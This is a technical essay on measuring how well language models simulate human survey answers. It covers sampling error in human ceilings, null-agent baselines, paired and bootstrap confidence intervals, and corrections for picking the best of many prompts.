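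## Human ceilings and sampling error

A model that knew a population's exact views would still get an imperfect score on most benchmarks, because researchers compare it with a sample of that population. If people in general split evenly on a yes-or-no question and 30 of them answer, the sample is more likely to split 17 to 13 or 16 to 14 than exactly in half. The true distribution's expected total variation distance (TVD) from such a sample is about 0.07. For n respondents and any number of options, it is roughly

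expected TVD ≈ Σₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (2πn))

so halving it takes four times as many respondents. The table shows what happens on question A of the running example (40, 30, 20 and 10 percent) if the target comes from 30 people.

| Agent | TVD from the population | Expected TVD from 30 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0 | 0.12 |
| Example model | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Uniform null | 0.20 | 0.23 |
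| Always the first option | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Sampling error lowers the best agent's score most and barely affects the worst agent's, so good models look more like null agents. On a scale where the uniform null scores zero, the true distribution would score only about 48 out of 100. Sampling error even raises the score of the per-item majority null, because that null picks whichever option happened to come out ahead in the sample.

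Subtracting 0.12 from every distance wouldn't fix this. It would give the example model a distance of 0.06, when its real distance is 0.15. Squared distances are easier to correct, because there the error simply adds on:

expected squared distance from the sample = squared distance from the population + Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / n

On question A, the example model's squared distance is 0.030 from the population and 0.053 from 30 respondents. The difference, 0.023, is the second term. A researcher can estimate that term from the sample by replacing pₖ with the observed shares and dividing by n − 1 instead of n.

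### Small groups

Sampling error may largely explain why no model did much better than the uniform null on the book ratings collected by Meister and colleagues. The 346 participants each rated 26 of the 235 books, or about 38 ratings per book. Splitting them by party or by sex left an average of at most about 19 ratings per book in each group. A perfect model would therefore have had a TVD of about 0.15, compared with 0.223 for the uniform null and 0.207 for the best model. This error is much smaller for the political questions, which came from surveys with thousands of respondents, so the gap between the results on books and politics is partly due to sample size.

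Sampling error can also make unusual groups look harder to simulate. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, had eight models predict the answers of Americans with one, two or three stated characteristics, such as Black Republicans, on 15 Pew surveys. They split each human group in half at random and measured the total variation distance (TVD) between the halves. The average distance rose from 0.079 for groups defined by one characteristic to 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three, because the groups get smaller. GPT-4o-mini's error also rose, from 0.212 to 0.238 and 0.269.

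Republican atheists had one of the highest raw errors, 0.277. Rennard and Xypolopoulos attribute 0.099 of it to sampling error and the remaining 0.178 to the model, which would make this group easier to predict than the average typical group. Simple subtraction overcorrects, as the example above shows, so 0.178 is probably too low. More convincingly, they also found that rare combinations of characteristics were no harder to predict than common ones among groups with at least 100 respondents, where sampling error matters less.

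Czolgowski and Iyasele had a similar problem when they looked for the groups that each model matched worst, since a group might have 15 respondents or 350. They bootstrapped each distance, recalculating it many times on respondents drawn with replacement from the group, and ranked groups by the lower end of the resulting interval. This keeps most small groups off the list unless their distance is clearly high, but it doesn't remove the upward bias, because each resample adds its own sampling error.

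### Estimating a ceiling from the sample

Researchers can estimate a ceiling in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable. With 30 respondents on question A, the expected TVD is

- 0.12 between the true distribution and the sample
- 0.17 between the sample and a second sample of 30 people
- 0.24 between two halves of the sample, with 15 people each

A model that beats a second sample of people has therefore only avoided that sample's sampling error, which isn't a superhuman feat. The distance between two halves of the group is about twice the distance between a perfect model and the full group, so the comparison in Rennard and Xypolopoulos's study is lenient towards the models.

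The split-half method divides the respondents at random, scores one half against the other, and averages over many divisions. If the score is a correlation r, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates what two full-sized samples would get:

r(full) = 2r / (1 + r)

*The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how people and language models anchor the meaning of words, estimated the correlation between two full panels of raters from 1,000 random splits of about 30 raters per word. For abstract words, the estimate was 0.924. A second estimate, calculated from the raters' variance, was close, at 0.941. But a model that predicted the average rating across all possible raters would correlate with one panel at about √0.924, or 0.96, so a model could score above 0.924 without anything being wrong.

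With a large sample, repeated subsampling is more flexible. The researcher draws, say, 30 people, scores their answers against everyone else's, and repeats this for many draws and several sizes. Because the rest of the sample is close to the population, the result approximates a perfect model's expected score against 30 respondents. The researcher can also compare a group of 300 with a group of 30 more fairly by repeatedly drawing 30 people from the larger group.

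These methods treat all disagreement between people as real, but some of it comes from careless answers. Correcting for carelessness can raise or lower the ceiling. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) found that an informal human ceiling shifts substantially with the choice of statistical estimator. A paper that says a model has "reached human level" should state how it calculated that level.

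### Asking the same people again

For predictions about individuals, the usual ceiling is how consistently people repeat their own answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made this comparison well known in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave a language model the transcripts, and had it answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey as each person. The model matched 68.85 percent of people's answers. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched 81.25 percent of their own earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a "normalized accuracy" of 0.85.

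This ratio adjusts for the human ceiling but not for the score of a null model. A random agent would have been right 27 percent of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 0.33. If the most common answer to each question were right 60 percent of the time, always giving it would score 0.74. Rescaling so that this second null scores 0 and the human ceiling scores 1 would give the model (68.85 − 60) / (81.25 − 60), or 0.42, compared with 0.85 under the original ratio.

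A revised version of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5, reports both a null baseline and a human ceiling for some tests. On personality traits, predicting the sample average for everyone gave a mean error of 0.65 points, and using people's own second answers as the prediction gave 0.30. The simulation that saw both interviews and survey answers had an error of 0.47, about halfway between. In economic games with real money, scored from 0 to 1, the error was 0.28 for the sample average and 0.21 for people's own second answers. All five kinds of simulation had errors between 0.27 and 0.29, so extra information about each person did not bring them closer to the human ceiling.

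People's own consistency isn't a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy. Suppose someone answers the same question twice, each time independently picking one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. Their two answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, but a model that always gives the more likely answer will be right 80 percent of the time. Dividing 0.8 by 0.68 gives a normalized accuracy of 1.18. Measured consistency also depends on the time between the two surveys, since people may remember their answers after a short gap and change their minds over a long one.

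### When the input sets the limit

A model may also fall short because its input doesn't contain the answer. In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) gave three GPT models the comments that about 10,000 baseball fans wrote after a game and asked them to predict each fan's rating of the experience, from 0 to 10. GPT-4.1 came within one point of the fan's rating 67 percent of the time with a basic prompt and 69 percent with a better one. The newer GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4.1 with the basic prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini did worse.

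The content of the comments mattered far more. On clearly positive comments, the better setups came within one point 83 to 86 percent of the time. On comments that mentioned practical problems such as queues or parking, the rate was 42 to 44 percent, mostly because the models guessed too low for fans who had enjoyed the game anyway. Hong and colleagues, who work for a company that sells text analysis, conclude that part of the gap is a bias that prompts can correct and the rest comes from information the fans never wrote down.

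The second part of that conclusion is plausible, but the study doesn't establish where the limit lies. Three related models can share a weakness, and a better reader might infer more from the same comments. Skewed ratings also contribute to the pattern. Roughly half the fans gave a 9 or a 10, so an agent that always answered 9 would be within one point of their ratings and of every 8. It would probably do especially well on the positive comments. Scoring this agent on each type of comment would show how much of the difference comes from the text and how much from the ratings.

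### People who guess what others think

People's estimates of how a group answered are not a ceiling for model scores. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate how groups such as Democrats or women had answered the political and book questions, using the same prompts that the models received. The workers' estimates had an average TVD of 0.250. Five of the six model results listed beside this figure were better, and GPT-4 did best, with 0.204.

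The workers were guessing other people's opinions, as the models were, and people are often bad at this, especially when they guess the opinions of the other political party. Meister and colleagues are therefore not much reassured that the models did better than the workers, and point out that nobody would base a survey on participants' guesses about other people. The uniform null averages about 0.30 on the same two datasets, so the workers did only modestly better than guessing with no information. Human guesses are a useful reference for a company that would otherwise ask its staff what customers think, but the ceiling is the score of a second sample of the group itself.

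### Separate reference points for sampled answers

Sampling error can also come from the model's side. Meister and colleagues found that 30 draws from the true human distribution had an average TVD of 0.115 from that distribution, which they call the discretization error. When the human sample is large, a perfect model's expected distance is therefore about 0.115 if it writes out 30 answers and close to 0 if it states percentages.

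This affects one of their main findings, that models state distributions more accurately than they simulate them. When the models wrote out answers instead of stating percentages, the TVD rose by 0.049 for GPT-4 and by 0.099 for Claude 3 Opus. But 30 faithful draws from a slightly wrong distribution are also, on average, farther from the human distribution than the wrong distribution itself is. For the example model on question A, the expected TVD would rise from 0.15 to about 0.18. A similar effect could account for a third to a half of GPT-4's gap, but for no more than about a quarter of Claude 3 Opus's, so Claude 3 Opus does seem to sample badly.

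Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UNPREDICTABENCH*, build such a reference point into the metric. Their benchmark has 448 tasks with a known random process, such as drawing a number from a Poisson distribution with an average of 18. Each model answers 100 times, and the software compares its answers with 10,000 correct draws in four steps:

1. Calculate the Wasserstein distance W between the two sets.
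2. Pool all the answers and divide them at random into two sets of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the distance between these sets, repeat 999 times, and take the mean μ and standard deviation σ.
4. Report W − μ, and the z-score (W − μ) / σ.

The mean μ estimates the distance between two sets from the same source. A true random number generator has an average z-score of about −0.08, so zero is the ceiling here, not the level of a null agent. GPT-5.4's average z-score was between 9 and 11 on the text and code tasks, far higher than chance would produce.

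The method would also work for surveys, as long as the model gives individual answers. Z-scores aren't comparable between groups of different sizes, because the same mismatch produces a larger z-score in a larger sample. W − μ avoids most of that problem, but like any simple subtraction, it makes imperfect models look closer than they are.

Abaskohi and colleagues also report how often a model passes a statistical test, meaning that the test fails to distinguish its answers from correct draws. With one answer per task, every model passes every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passes on 98 percent of tasks with two answers per task, but on only 5 percent with 100. Passing the test on a small sample is therefore no evidence of a good match.

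### Testing a model against a null agent

*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* also tests whether model and human answers could come from the same distribution. This is separate from whether a model beats a null agent, which is best tested by comparing the model with the null agent on each question.

Suppose a model has an average TVD of 0.20 on 100 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across questions, and the uniform null has an average of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If a researcher treats the scores as unrelated, the 95 percent interval for the model's lead runs from −0.006 to 0.066, which includes zero. But both tend to score worse on the same questions, and if their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the lead varies less than either score. The interval then runs from 0.013 to 0.047, so the model is clearly ahead.

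Pairing widens the interval when the two scores move in opposite directions. This may happen with a model whose predictions are widely spread, because it does well where people disagree, while the majority null does well where they agree. The paired interval is still the correct one in that case.

The bootstrap gives such an interval without assuming a particular distribution for the data. The researcher draws questions with replacement, averages the model's lead across them, repeats this thousands of times and keeps the middle 95 percent of the results. Drawing whole questions, with all their groups, prompts and repeated runs, matters because one badly worded question affects 60 of the 6,000 scores in a benchmark with 100 questions and 60 groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos draw whole surveys, since questions from one survey share a topic and respondents. For one of their tests, Park and colleagues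 resample both participants and questions, which suits a claim about new people and new questions.

Null agents' scores need confidence intervals too. The uniform null always gives the same answer, but its score depends on which questions and people were sampled for the benchmark. Meister and colleagues report a 95 percent interval of ±0.007 around its average TVD, about as wide as the models' intervals. A null built from human data, such as the average-human null, has to be rebuilt in every resample. A model's interval can overlap the null's even when the paired difference between their scores is clear, so a paper should also report an interval for that difference.

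### The best of many tries

A researcher who tries 20 prompts and reports the best one should compare it with the best of 20 null agents. On 100 two-choice items, one random agent is expected to get 50 percent, but the best of 20 is expected to get about 59 percent. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose this maximum as the standard baseline. With n items and t tries,

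expected best accuracy = (1/n) Σₖ k [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ]

where F(k) is the probability that one random agent gets at most k items right. The result is about 58 percent for 10 tries and 64 percent for 200. More items help a lot. On 1,000 items, the best of 20 random agents would get only about 53 percent.

The same reasoning gives a significance test. If the best prompt gets a items right, the probability that the best of t random agents does at least as well is

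p = 1 − F(a − 1)ᵗ

A single random agent has about a 1 percent chance of getting 62 or more out of 100, and the best of 20 such agents has a 19 percent chance.

Yauney and Mimno tested six small language models on 16 tasks, trying up to 200 different sets of prompt examples. The best result beat the ordinary chance level in 255 of 288 experiments. In 56 of those 255 (22 percent), it did not beat the best result from the same number of random guessers. This stronger baseline was also better at predicting whether a prompt would beat chance on new items.

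Their formula assumes that the tries are independent. Twenty wordings of one prompt usually give similar answers, so they amount to fewer than 20 independent tries, and the correction is too strict. The formula also covers only random guessing on items with one right answer. For other metrics, a researcher can shuffle the human answers between questions, as in the earlier test, score every prompt against the shuffled answers and record the best score. Repeating this many times shows how high the best score would be by luck, and accounts for the similarity between prompts.

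Simulation studies can be set up in many ways, so the best setup may score well by luck. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological scales in 252 defensible ways, using nine models and varying their settings, the amount of demographic information and how the questions were presented. If all 252 had produced answers unrelated to the people and independent of one another, the best would still have had a correlation of about 0.3 with the real scores. Cummins also repeated part of a published study with 66 setups, and the correlation between human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Setups that did well on one measure often did badly on another.

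Choosing the better of even two candidates raises the chance level. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether a model that is told about two characteristics uses both. For Black Republicans, for instance, they compared the model's error with the sum of its errors for Black people and for Republicans, and with whichever of those two errors fitted better alone. For GPT-4o-mini, the single error fitted better than the sum 78.4 percent of the time. In artificial data, it still fitted better 40.3 percent of the time when the sum was correct by design, and only 84.3 percent of the time when a single error was correct. On a scale where 40.3 percent is 0 and 84.3 percent is 1, GPT-4o-mini's 78.4 percent is 0.87, which is strong evidence that the model mostly used one characteristic.

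The simplest protection is to choose the prompt using one set of questions and report its score on another. If the researcher uses the second set only once, the ordinary null agents are again the right comparison.
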